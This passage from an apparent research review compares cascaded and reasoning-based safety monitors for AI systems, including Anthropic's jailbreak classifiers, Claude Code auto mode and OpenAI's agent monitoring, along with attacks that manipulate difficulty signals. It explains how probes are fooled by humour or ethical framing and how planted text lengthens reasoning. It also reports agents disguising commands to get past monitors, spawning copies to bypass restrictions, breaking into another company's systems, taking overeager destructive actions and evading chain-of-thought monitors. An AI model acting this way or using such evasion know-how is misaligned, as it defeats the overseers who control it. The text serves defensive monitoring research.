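The cascade also beat either monitor alone when the second monitor, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, was less accurate than the probe. This is probably because the two made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged the scores. Chegini and colleagues saw a similar benefit on hallucination detection from averaging a model's direct score with its score after reasoning. An operator can get this benefit by running both monitors on every input, and needs a difficulty signal only to avoid doing that.

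The test data may make the savings look larger than they would be in practice. GPT-4o labelled the conversations by rating their stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed any with a rating from 4 to 7 or with low confidence. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the conversations that a probe would probably send on for a second check, and a language model may give uncertain answers on those too.

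### Guards that choose whether to reason

Guards could save a lot of time by reasoning only about some inputs. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested a guard that writes a case for the input being safe, writes a case for it being unsafe, and then weighs the two. This took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guard that didn't reason. If a guard gave a quick verdict on every prompt and reasoned about one in ten, it would take about 0.13 seconds on average, which is twice as long as the quick verdict alone instead of ten times as long. Shortening the reasoning also saves time. The paper cites an earlier measurement in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to response time and a single sentence of reasoning added 35%.

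*SafeHarness* (2026), a security system for AI agents, uses a language model to decide which tool calls need more reasoning. Before each call, the model labels it SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE and gives a brief reason. The system allows safe calls and blocks unsafe ones. For an uncertain call, it uses a second prompt that asks for causal reasoning about whether the call is legitimate or comes from an injection. An injection is a set of instructions that an attacker has planted in text the agent reads. If the answer is injection, the system blocks the call and returns the agent to its last saved state.

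This design depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty and reporting it in a single word. Chegini and colleagues found that thresholds based on a model's stated confidence worked much worse than thresholds based on its token probabilities, at least when the model answered without reasoning. The first prompt includes at most 500 characters of context about the task, plus up to five earlier steps, so the model might confidently answer SAFE because the suspicious part was cut off.

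*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses token probabilities instead. The guard gives its verdict in the first token, and the probability of that token serves as its confidence. It can then continue with a written explanation, which the paper recommends for moderation review and auditing. An operator could request the explanation or run a different monitor when the probability is low. The explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate because it comes afterward.

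Other guards give the operator more control over reasoning effort. *SingGuard* has fast, hybrid and slow settings, which range from giving a direct verdict to checking the content against each rule in a written policy. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, has a classification mode for real-time use and a reasoning mode for audits and incident investigations. Operators can choose a setting based on how quickly someone needs the answer, regardless of the input's difficulty.

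A guard can also learn to vary the length of its reasoning. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) trains a guard for text, images, video and audio, and rewards short reasoning only on examples the guard judges correctly. Long reasoning on examples it gets wrong loses no reward, so the guard isn't trained to be brief on hard cases. In deployment, no labels identify the hard cases, so the guard has to recognise them from the input.

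Choosing when to reason improves accuracy only if the reasoning can change the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) suggests that a chain of thought adds little in moderation, which may be a short decision with few possible answers. This fits Na's conclusion that a guard's verdict is usually set before it reasons. For images, the paper's analysis suggests that the vision encoder, the part of a guard that turns an image into numbers, may limit guards that reason as much as it limits guards that don't. If so, a hard image may need a better encoder rather than a longer chain of thought.

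Some researchers are trying to make reasoning take little enough compute to use on every input. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a guard on written reasoning, then gradually replaces the text with internal steps, using the same number for every input. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also keeps the reasoning internal and can reconstruct a readable version afterwards without changing the verdict. If guards like these turn out to be as accurate as those that write out their reasoning, operators will have less need to reserve reasoning for difficult inputs.

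### What difficulty signals measure

A good difficulty signal has to select inputs where the second check can correct the first check's mistakes, which is harder than selecting inputs where the first check is often wrong. Liu and colleagues measured this on ToxicChat by comparing their two probes on the exchanges selected by each signal, about half of the total in each case. The larger probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on exchanges near the linear probe's boundary, but only about 7 points more accurate on exchanges where the diffusion model was unsure of its words. The same amount of extra computation therefore corrected almost twice as many mistakes when the signal came from the linear probe.

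More computation can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Oldfield and colleagues' probes flagged two ToxicChat requests that the dataset labels harmless, one for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. The researchers considered the flags reasonable because the probes had learned from a dataset with different standards. A larger probe trained on the same labels would probably flag them too, but a language model given the operator's policy might not. The best second check therefore depends on why the first one is uncertain.

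In the D²-Monitor tests on WildGuardMix, between 64% and 88% of the prompts that the monitor escalated as difficult came from the adversarial part of the dataset, compared with 47% of all the test prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts push a model towards a borderline decision, which keeps the probe's score near its boundary. If this holds elsewhere, a monitor that escalates difficult inputs would also escalate many attacks.

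However, some of the adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix are harmless ones written in the style of a jailbreak. The overlap would also be much weaker in real traffic. By these percentages, the monitor was two to eight times as likely to escalate an adversarial prompt as an ordinary one. If one real prompt in 1,000 were adversarial and the ratio were five, only about 0.5% of escalated prompts would be adversarial, so an operator couldn't treat escalation as evidence of an attack. Adversarial prompts also made up 38 to 46% of the prompts with no hesitation steps, which never reach the larger probe.

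A signal based on the first monitor's own score also can't reveal that monitor's confident mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues wrote prompts to mislead their probe and found that humour could lower the score of a high-stakes request. Placing the request after a harmless one could also lower the score, as in a prompt that asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. Ethical language had a similar effect, as in prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". A small drop may leave the score in the middle of the range and trigger a second check, but a large drop makes the request look easy and harmless, so it doesn't trigger one.

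Both the probes and the signals have trouble with unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues compared D²-Monitor with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small language model that gives a verdict without reasoning. They trained both on WildGuardMix and tested them on all three datasets. The table gives F1 scores. The range for D²-Monitor covers two diffusion models and two designs of the larger probe.

| Test data | Llama Guard 3 1B | D²-Monitor |
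|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 89.9 | 88.2–89.5 |
| ToxicChat | 80.4 | 71.6–75.3 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | 74.5 | 66.8–70.5 |

The probe and Llama Guard were about equally good on familiar data, although Llama Guard has more than a thousand times as many parameters. Llama Guard was clearly better on new data. It doesn't reason, so longer thinking can't explain the advantage. The variety of text it was trained on may explain it, since a probe learns what counts as harmful only from its labelled examples. Llama Guard was still far from reliable, as only 51% of its flags on ToxicChat were correct.

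The comparison also favoured D²-Monitor because the researchers retuned its margin and its limit on hesitation steps on labelled examples from each new dataset. On ToxicChat, the choice of settings changed F1 by up to 3.5 points for one of the diffusion models, while the monitor's lead over the best other probe was only 3.1 points. An operator without labelled examples of the new traffic could easily lose that lead.

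These results favour a language model over a larger probe as the second check when the traffic is likely to change. Two probes that read the same activations and learned from the same examples will probably fail on many of the same inputs, so the second would correct few of the first's mistakes. But the language model can help only with the inputs that the first probe sends it, so the probe also has to work well on new traffic. Adapting the probe may not take much data. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 labelled conversations from the new setting improved theirs significantly.

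## Evidence from deployed monitoring systems

The monitors in the last section ran mostly on labelled datasets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also published figures on monitors they built for their own products, including some measurements on live traffic. Most of these monitors use little compute on most inputs and more on a few. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents instead ran the company's strongest model on almost everything. No company has published a test that varied only the monitor's effort, but the figures show how much compute each design uses and what mistakes it makes.

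### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that guard Claude against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The oldest uses one classifier for the request and a smaller one for the response. The exchange classifier replaces both with a single model that reads the request and response together. The two-stage cascade runs a small exchange classifier on everything and sends about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. The production system also has two stages, but its first stage is a linear probe.

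The researchers offered bounties for jailbreaks that worked across eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table shows compute relative to the oldest system.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
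|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The small classifier in the two-stage cascade costs about a third as much to run as the large one, which runs on only 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the money therefore went on screening harmless traffic, and making the large classifier cheaper or calling it less often could have saved at most the remaining 23%.

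The cascade also deserves less credit for the savings than the table suggests. It used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer and more efficient large classifier would have given a threefold reduction without any cascade. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. (The rounded costs above would give 2.3.)

Replacing the small classifier with a probe eliminated most of the remaining compute. In the two-stage cascade, the large classifier used 23% of the 27.8 units, or 6.4, to read 10% of traffic. At that rate, reading the 5.5% that the probe escalates should take about 3.5 units, which is the reported total for the whole production system. So of the 24.3 units saved, about 21.4 came from no longer running a language model on every exchange and 2.9 from escalating fewer exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute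 for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

The evidence on robustness is thinner than the evidence on cost because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the production system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would have found one or none about half the time. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems are harder to break than the oldest, because testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about a million attempts on the newer systems and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated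 tools.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the first published version to 0.05% for the production system, but the drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version in the table. The production system also refuses about 120 to 140 more exchanges per million than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. One possible reason is that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

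Cunningham and colleagues measured the production figures in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where the system scored real exchanges without acting on them. The figures are good evidence about cost and about how often ordinary users would trigger the system, but they can't show how attackers would respond once it began to block them.

### How the production system combines its scores

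In the simple cascade from the theory section, the second monitor's verdict is final. Anthropic's production system averages the two scores instead. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange, and the system computes:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, the natural logarithms of the odds of harm. A 50% chance has a logit of 0, a 90% chance has a logit of 2.2, and a 20% chance has a logit of −1.4. If the probe gives an exchange a 90% chance of being harmful and the classifier gives it 20%, the final score is 0.55 × 2.2 − 0.45 × 1.4, or about 0.58, which corresponds to a 64% chance. In a simple cascade, the classifier would have cleared this exchange. Here, the classifier would have to put the chance of harm at about 6% or less to bring the combined estimate below 50%.

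This rule helps if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, and apparently they do. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the large classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, although all three learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the large classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these combinations using the same exchanges on which they measured the results, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated, but equal weights worked almost as well.

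The probe also scores every token as Claude writes, so the system can escalate halfway through a response instead of having to judge the whole exchange in advance. Acting on individual scores would create many chances for a false alarm, since one high score anywhere would trigger escalation. The researchers therefore trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, and in use the system keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens.

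Neither stage writes a chain of thought. These results support using more compute on suspicious exchanges, but they don't show whether the extra compute should be used for reasoning.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google used a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the inputs it scores high or low, and a separate language model classifies the rest, so the cascade escalates uncertain inputs instead of suspicious ones. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the paper's results for the full cascade come from test sets, not live traffic.

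The best cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The error rate is the weighted average from the first section, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Flash alone had an error rate of 2.04%, while the probe alone had 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. Kramár and colleagues also say that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. By the cascade formula, sending 8% of inputs to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the figure of a fiftieth may describe a cascade that sent Flash only about 2% of inputs, or one that sent it unusually short inputs.

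Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to the language model made the cascade less accurate. This makes sense, because Flash made mistakes on inputs that the probe judged correctly. Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 7% for the probe, and missed 9% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2% for the probe. However, Flash missed only 21% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten to disguise them, while the probe missed 42%. The confidence intervals around most of the cascade's results overlap, so the exact share of inputs at which accuracy peaks is uncertain.

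Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that thought before answering, was no better. It had an error of 2.21% alone, and cascades that used it were less accurate for their cost than cascades that used Flash, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's thinking. Pro flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash (7% against 14%) but missed more short attacks (16% against 9%). Pro may simply have been more lenient. Both models returned only a verdict, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust.

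The main obstacle to deployment was the length of real prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over a whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where a few harmful sentences can sit among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The chosen probe calculates a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, which cut the misses to 3%. Taking the highest score can easily cause too many false alarms. One variant missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

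Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. If the plain linear probe scored the buried attacks as low as these misses suggest, a cascade using that probe would have passed nearly all of them as safe without sending them to Flash.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The monitor for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the closest to a direct test of selective reasoning among deployed systems with published error rates. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this monitor, which makes these decisions in the user's place.

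Simple rules handle most actions. The system allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching a project, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo with version control. Everything else goes to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version, which works in two steps:

1. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and answers with a single token, which either blocks or allows the latest action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
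2. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same material again, reasons in writing and gives a final verdict.

The prompts for the two steps differ only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse almost all the computation from reading the first prompt. Most of the computation the second step adds is for reasoning.

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work, 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but does something the user didn't authorise. For instance, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server.

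The one-token filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, which Anthropic treats as harmless, and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the synthetic ones. Adding the reasoning step cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17% for overeager actions and 5.7% for synthetic ones.

| Actions tested | Blocked by the filter | Cleared after reasoning | Still blocked |
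|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 850 | 810 (95%) | 40 (5%) |
| 52 overeager actions | about 49 | 5 or 6 (11%) | about 43 (89%) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts | 982 | 39 (4%) | 943 (96%) |

Reasoning about the actions that the filter flagged removed 95% of the false alarms and kept about 90% of the real overeager actions. Because this second check saw only flagged actions, it could not catch any that the filter missed, but it lets the filter flag far more actions than users would otherwise tolerate.

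Suppose 1,000 of every million actions that reach the monitor are dangerous. The filter alone would correctly block 934 of them and wrongly block about 85,000 safe actions. With reasoning, the monitor would correctly block 830 and wrongly block about 4,000. The share of blocks that are correct would rise from 1% to 17%, but the monitor would allow 104 more dangerous actions.

The filter would raise too many false alarms to be used by itself. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve the user. A harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 monitored actions at a false positive rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

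Reasoning about every action could raise recall from 83%, the figure for the two steps together, to at most about 90%. The reasoning monitor would still clear the five or six overeager actions it cleared in the test, even if it caught all those the filter missed. It would also have to reason roughly twelve times as often on ordinary traffic. Anthropic did not publish this comparison, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about seven percentage points.

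These figures come from only 52 cases, so the 17% miss rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases were drawn from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the filter, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate may be lower than it would be on new cases.

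### Why the reasoning step misses dangerous actions

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and Claude then overwrites the history of the shared code, even though the user never mentioned doing that. Or a user might approve one action, and the monitor then treats that as permission for a similar one later.

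The reasoning models in the Apple study also lost recall at strict thresholds, but they did so because of confident false alarms. Auto mode's reasoning step makes the opposite error, justifying actions that the filter was right to block. The instructions may partly explain this, since the filter treats doubtful permission as a reason to block, while the reasoning step has to decide whether the permission is good enough. Anthropic says it tried changing the prompt to fix the problem, but every change did more harm than good.

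Averaging the filter's score with the reasoning verdict, as the jailbreak system does with its two scores, might recover some of the lost cases, because a very confident block from the filter would be harder to overrule. Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

Giving the monitor better information did help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some of those that got past the monitor. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more facts about the coding environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, and also added explicit rules about where different kinds of data may go.

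Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks while making the changes, so the results on a separate set it never saw are more convincing. On that set, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so neither overall miss rate is comparable with the 17% for overeager actions.

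However long it reasoned, the monitor could not have worked out whether a repository was public if its input didn't include that information. But when Anthropic gave the monitor the agent's own messages and tool outputs, results on the overeager actions got worse, perhaps because the agent's explanations made its actions sound reasonable. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The useful additions were facts that the agent could not slant.

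### Auto mode against human review

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Asking the user every time, which is the alternative to auto mode, is also a form of monitoring, and Anthropic tested how well it works.

A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

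The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding these testers' judgment to auto mode would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

The testers also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same. Users of the product likewise approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. Judging a plan is different from judging a single command, but the gap suggests that people examine a few important decisions more carefully than a long series of small ones. It may therefore make sense to ration human attention as well as compute.

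The study is strong evidence that people who face many routine requests will approve an obviously dangerous one. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects, who know the code and would suffer the damage. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while auto mode's misses in real sessions mostly involved actions the user may not have authorized. A command unrelated to the user's request is an easy case for a monitor that checks whether the user asked for it.

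Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, so the 89% is hard to interpret. The 0.4% false positive rate from the earlier test suggests that auto mode blocked few of them, but the monitor had changed since then. The study tested neither the one-token filter alone nor reasoning on every command, so it can't show how much of the 89% depends on selective effort.

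Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

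Another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, measured whether instructions planted in outside content could hijack the agent. No attack succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

### OpenAI's topic filters and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's monitoring for cybersecurity starts with a topic filter, as it does for biology and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a reasoning monitor then decides which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

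Topic filtering is easier than what Anthropic's probe does, because recognising that a conversation is about cybersecurity takes less judgment than recognising that someone is trying to misuse the answer. To evade a topic filter, an attacker has to hide the whole subject. But the filter also sends every legitimate question on the subject to the reasoning monitor, so a security engineer could trigger the monitor throughout the working day.

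This may be one reason why OpenAI's monitoring uses more compute than Anthropic's. As the first section mentioned, OpenAI's safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some launches, while Anthropic's jailbreak system adds about 1%. If reasoning about an exchange took twice as much compute as answering it, as in the first section's table, a 16% share would be enough to review about one exchange in ten. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because OpenAI's monitor covers several kinds of harm, and for image generation and the video model Sora 2 it checks the output repeatedly during generation.

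OpenAI also varies its effort over time. It says it often launches a new model with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. Early in a launch, nobody knows which inputs are difficult for the low-compute checks, so running compute-heavy monitoring broadly at first can supply the examples needed to decide what to escalate later. OpenAI has not published recall or false positive rates for the two stages together, so we can't tell how many harmful conversations the topic filters miss.

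### Reviewing almost everything with the strongest model

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, reportedly at the maximum reasoning effort. The monitor read the full record of each session, including the agent's inputs, chain of thought and actions. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI also ran other monitors on each session, including older models, which partly addresses the worry that a model might protect models like itself.

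This approach is close to the uniform high effort policy from the first section, so no lightweight filter can clear a harmful session before the strong monitor reads it. The remaining 0.1% came mostly from unusual or local setups that the system didn't yet cover, and was not left out to save compute.

The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage or scheming. It also caught everything employees had reported, but this is a weak test of recall because employees are likely to report the most visible problems. OpenAI gave no miss rate on planted examples and no comparison with a cheaper monitor, so the results don't show whether maximum effort caught anything a cascade would have missed.

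OpenAI has since extended the policy. In 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that monitoring now covers every internal use of Astra models with tools and alerts people who can stop the work.

The version for customers acts more quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring applies to all of Astra's external work with tools and has a "significant compute cost".

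OpenAI doesn't say how large the cost is or whether every action gets the same amount of reasoning. A "system of classifiers" could easily be a cascade. Checking every action doesn't imply equal effort on each one, since Anthropic's probe also runs on every exchange, yet its system spends more effort on some exchanges than on others.

OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought may therefore have less evidence to find, however long it reasons.

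### Blocking in real time and reviewing afterwards

The companies' choices make more sense when we compare how quickly each monitor has to act.

| System | What gets the costlier check | When the monitor acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers | The 5.5% of exchanges that the probe finds most suspicious | While Claude writes the response |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions that the one-token filter blocks (8.5% of ordinary ones) | Before the action runs |
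| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor | Conversations on the topic | Before the user sees the response, with some later checks |
| Google's test cascade | The 8% of inputs where the probe is uncertain | Before the model answers |
| OpenAI's internal coding monitor, March 2026 | 99.9% of traffic | Afterwards, with human review of serious cases within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for customers | Not published (the monitoring covers all work with tools) | During the task |

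The systems known to escalate selectively all have to act before harm occurs, while the only one that clearly used high effort on everything reviewed sessions after they ended. One reason for this difference is delay. If an agent takes 200 monitored actions in a session and a reasoning monitor needs five seconds for each, reasoning about every action would add almost 17 minutes. If only 8.5% of actions needed it, reasoning would add less than a minute and a half.

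Monitoring agents in real time also takes more computation than reviewing a finished session, which a reviewer can read once and reason about once. A real-time monitor has to give a verdict before each action, so if it always reasons, it may write 200 chains of thought instead of one. It also has to reread the growing session each time unless it can reuse earlier computation, as auto mode does between its two steps.

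The reviewer also has better evidence. A command to copy a file may look harmless until the agent uploads the copy an hour later. OpenAI's internal monitor could review the whole sequence, whereas a monitor that must approve the copy has to rule on it before the upload happens. Some misuse becomes clear only across many conversations. According to OpenAI, accounts that its cybersecurity classifiers flag often enough get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. This is also a form of escalation, but it applies to accounts rather than single exchanges.

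But a later review can't undo every kind of damage. The company can then ban an account, repair a system or retrain a model, but it can't retrieve a stolen password or make someone forget how to produce a toxin. Even a 30-minute delay is long when an agent can delete a database in seconds. Inside a company, other controls may limit the damage in the meantime, and the people affected are easy to reach. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has neither advantage, which may explain why OpenAI added automatic stopping when it brought its internal monitoring to customers.

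The two kinds of monitor also need different false positive rates. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, about 87% of harmless 500-action sessions will contain at least one false alarm. In auto mode, a false alarm usually just means the agent has to try again. If every alarm stopped the task, the product would be nearly useless for long jobs. To stop fewer than 1% of harmless 500-action tasks, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.002% per action. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

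OpenAI says it sometimes runs its reasoning monitor alongside the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait but the company can still intervene if the monitor finds something unsafe. For some customers, GPT-5.4's cybersecurity safeguards work this way and block individual messages once the classifiers detect a high risk. The user may see part of a harmful answer before the system intervenes, which is acceptable if a few sentences do little harm and the full answer would do much more.

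A company can also use a slow, thorough review to measure what its real-time monitor misses. In the earlier example of a million monitored actions, auto mode would allow 170 dangerous actions and about 995,000 harmless ones, or one dangerous action in roughly 5,900. People could not read that many actions to find each miss, but a reasoning monitor could read a random sample overnight. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless actions, people would have to check about 23 false alarms for every dangerous action in the sample. That is manageable, but the second monitor would need to recognise the first one's mistakes, and a copy of auto mode's reasoning step would probably accept the same doubtful permission.

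## Adversarial tests of difficulty signals

A cascade uses a score to decide how closely to check an exchange, and the people or models it monitors write much of the text that score is based on. If they manipulate the score, the cascade can fail in two ways. In false difficulty, a harmless input looks hard or suspicious, so the cascade runs its high-compute check unnecessarily. In false ease, a harmful input looks plainly harmless, so the low-compute check clears it and no further check runs.

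False ease matters more for safety than false difficulty. A harmful input that looks easy gets through, and the error goes unnoticed because nobody reviews exchanges that passed. If a harmless input looks hard, the more expensive check will usually clear it, and the operator can see the extra work in the bill and the length of the queue. False difficulty becomes a safety problem mainly when it uses up the budget and the operator starts skipping checks.

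### Slowdowns of early-exit networks and cascades

Researchers first measured false difficulty in systems much simpler than today's monitors. In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use far more time or energy than other inputs of the same size. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that sponge examples made some language models use about 30 times as much time or energy and increased a translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

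Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested early-exit networks and found that altered images removed 90 to 100% of the savings from exiting early. In one test, a small device ran the network up to its first exit and sent any image that did not exit there to a server. It normally sent 5% of the images from an easy dataset and 67% from a harder one, but it sent nearly all of the altered images. Average time rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on the easy dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 on the harder one. The increase was larger on the easy dataset because early exits had saved more time there.

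Training the networks on altered images helped only partly. On a scale where 0 means a network never exits early, one undefended network scored 0.77 on ordinary images and 0.01 under attack. Versions trained on altered images scored 0.32 to 0.44 under attack, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to about 72%.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade more like a monitor's. A small image classifier answers when it is confident and sends other images to a larger model on a shared server. Altering the images raised the share sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. This only doubled the server's work, but the server was already close to capacity, so a long queue formed. In the main simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users' requests rose about tenfold.

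The fewer inputs a cascade normally escalates, the more an attacker can increase its work. If it normally escalates a share p of inputs, an attacker can multiply the work per input by up to 1/p, which is about 2 for this image cascade and 18 for Anthropic's production system, which escalates 5.5%. Attackers rarely control most of the traffic, though. If they sent 5% of all exchanges and every one escalated, Anthropic's escalated share would rise from 5.5% to about 10%.

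### Slowdowns of reasoning models and guardrails

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tampered text can lengthen the reasoning of models that answer questions using web pages or other outside text. On one set of questions, it raised the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from about 160 tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as much. The model still answered every question correctly, so a user would have noticed only the delay.

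Newer models were no more resistant to attack than older ones. On another set of questions, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Results varied more among coding agents. Claude Code used at most 2.8 times its normal reasoning tokens, while OpenCode, running the open model Kimi K2.6, used up to 12.7 times.

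None of the defences that Kumar and colleagues tried worked well. Three guard products flagged none of the tampered text. Filtering the outside text with GPT-4o removed the extra reasoning in one version of the attack, but it also cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. In the other version, filtering left most of the extra reasoning in place, and no answer was correct. Paraphrasing the text removed most of the extra reasoning, but accuracy was only 40 to 50%.

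They also suggest setting the reasoning effort from trusted text alone, such as the user's question. This could work for a monitor that protects an agent's user from tampered web pages, but not for one that looks for misuse by the user, because then the question is untrusted.

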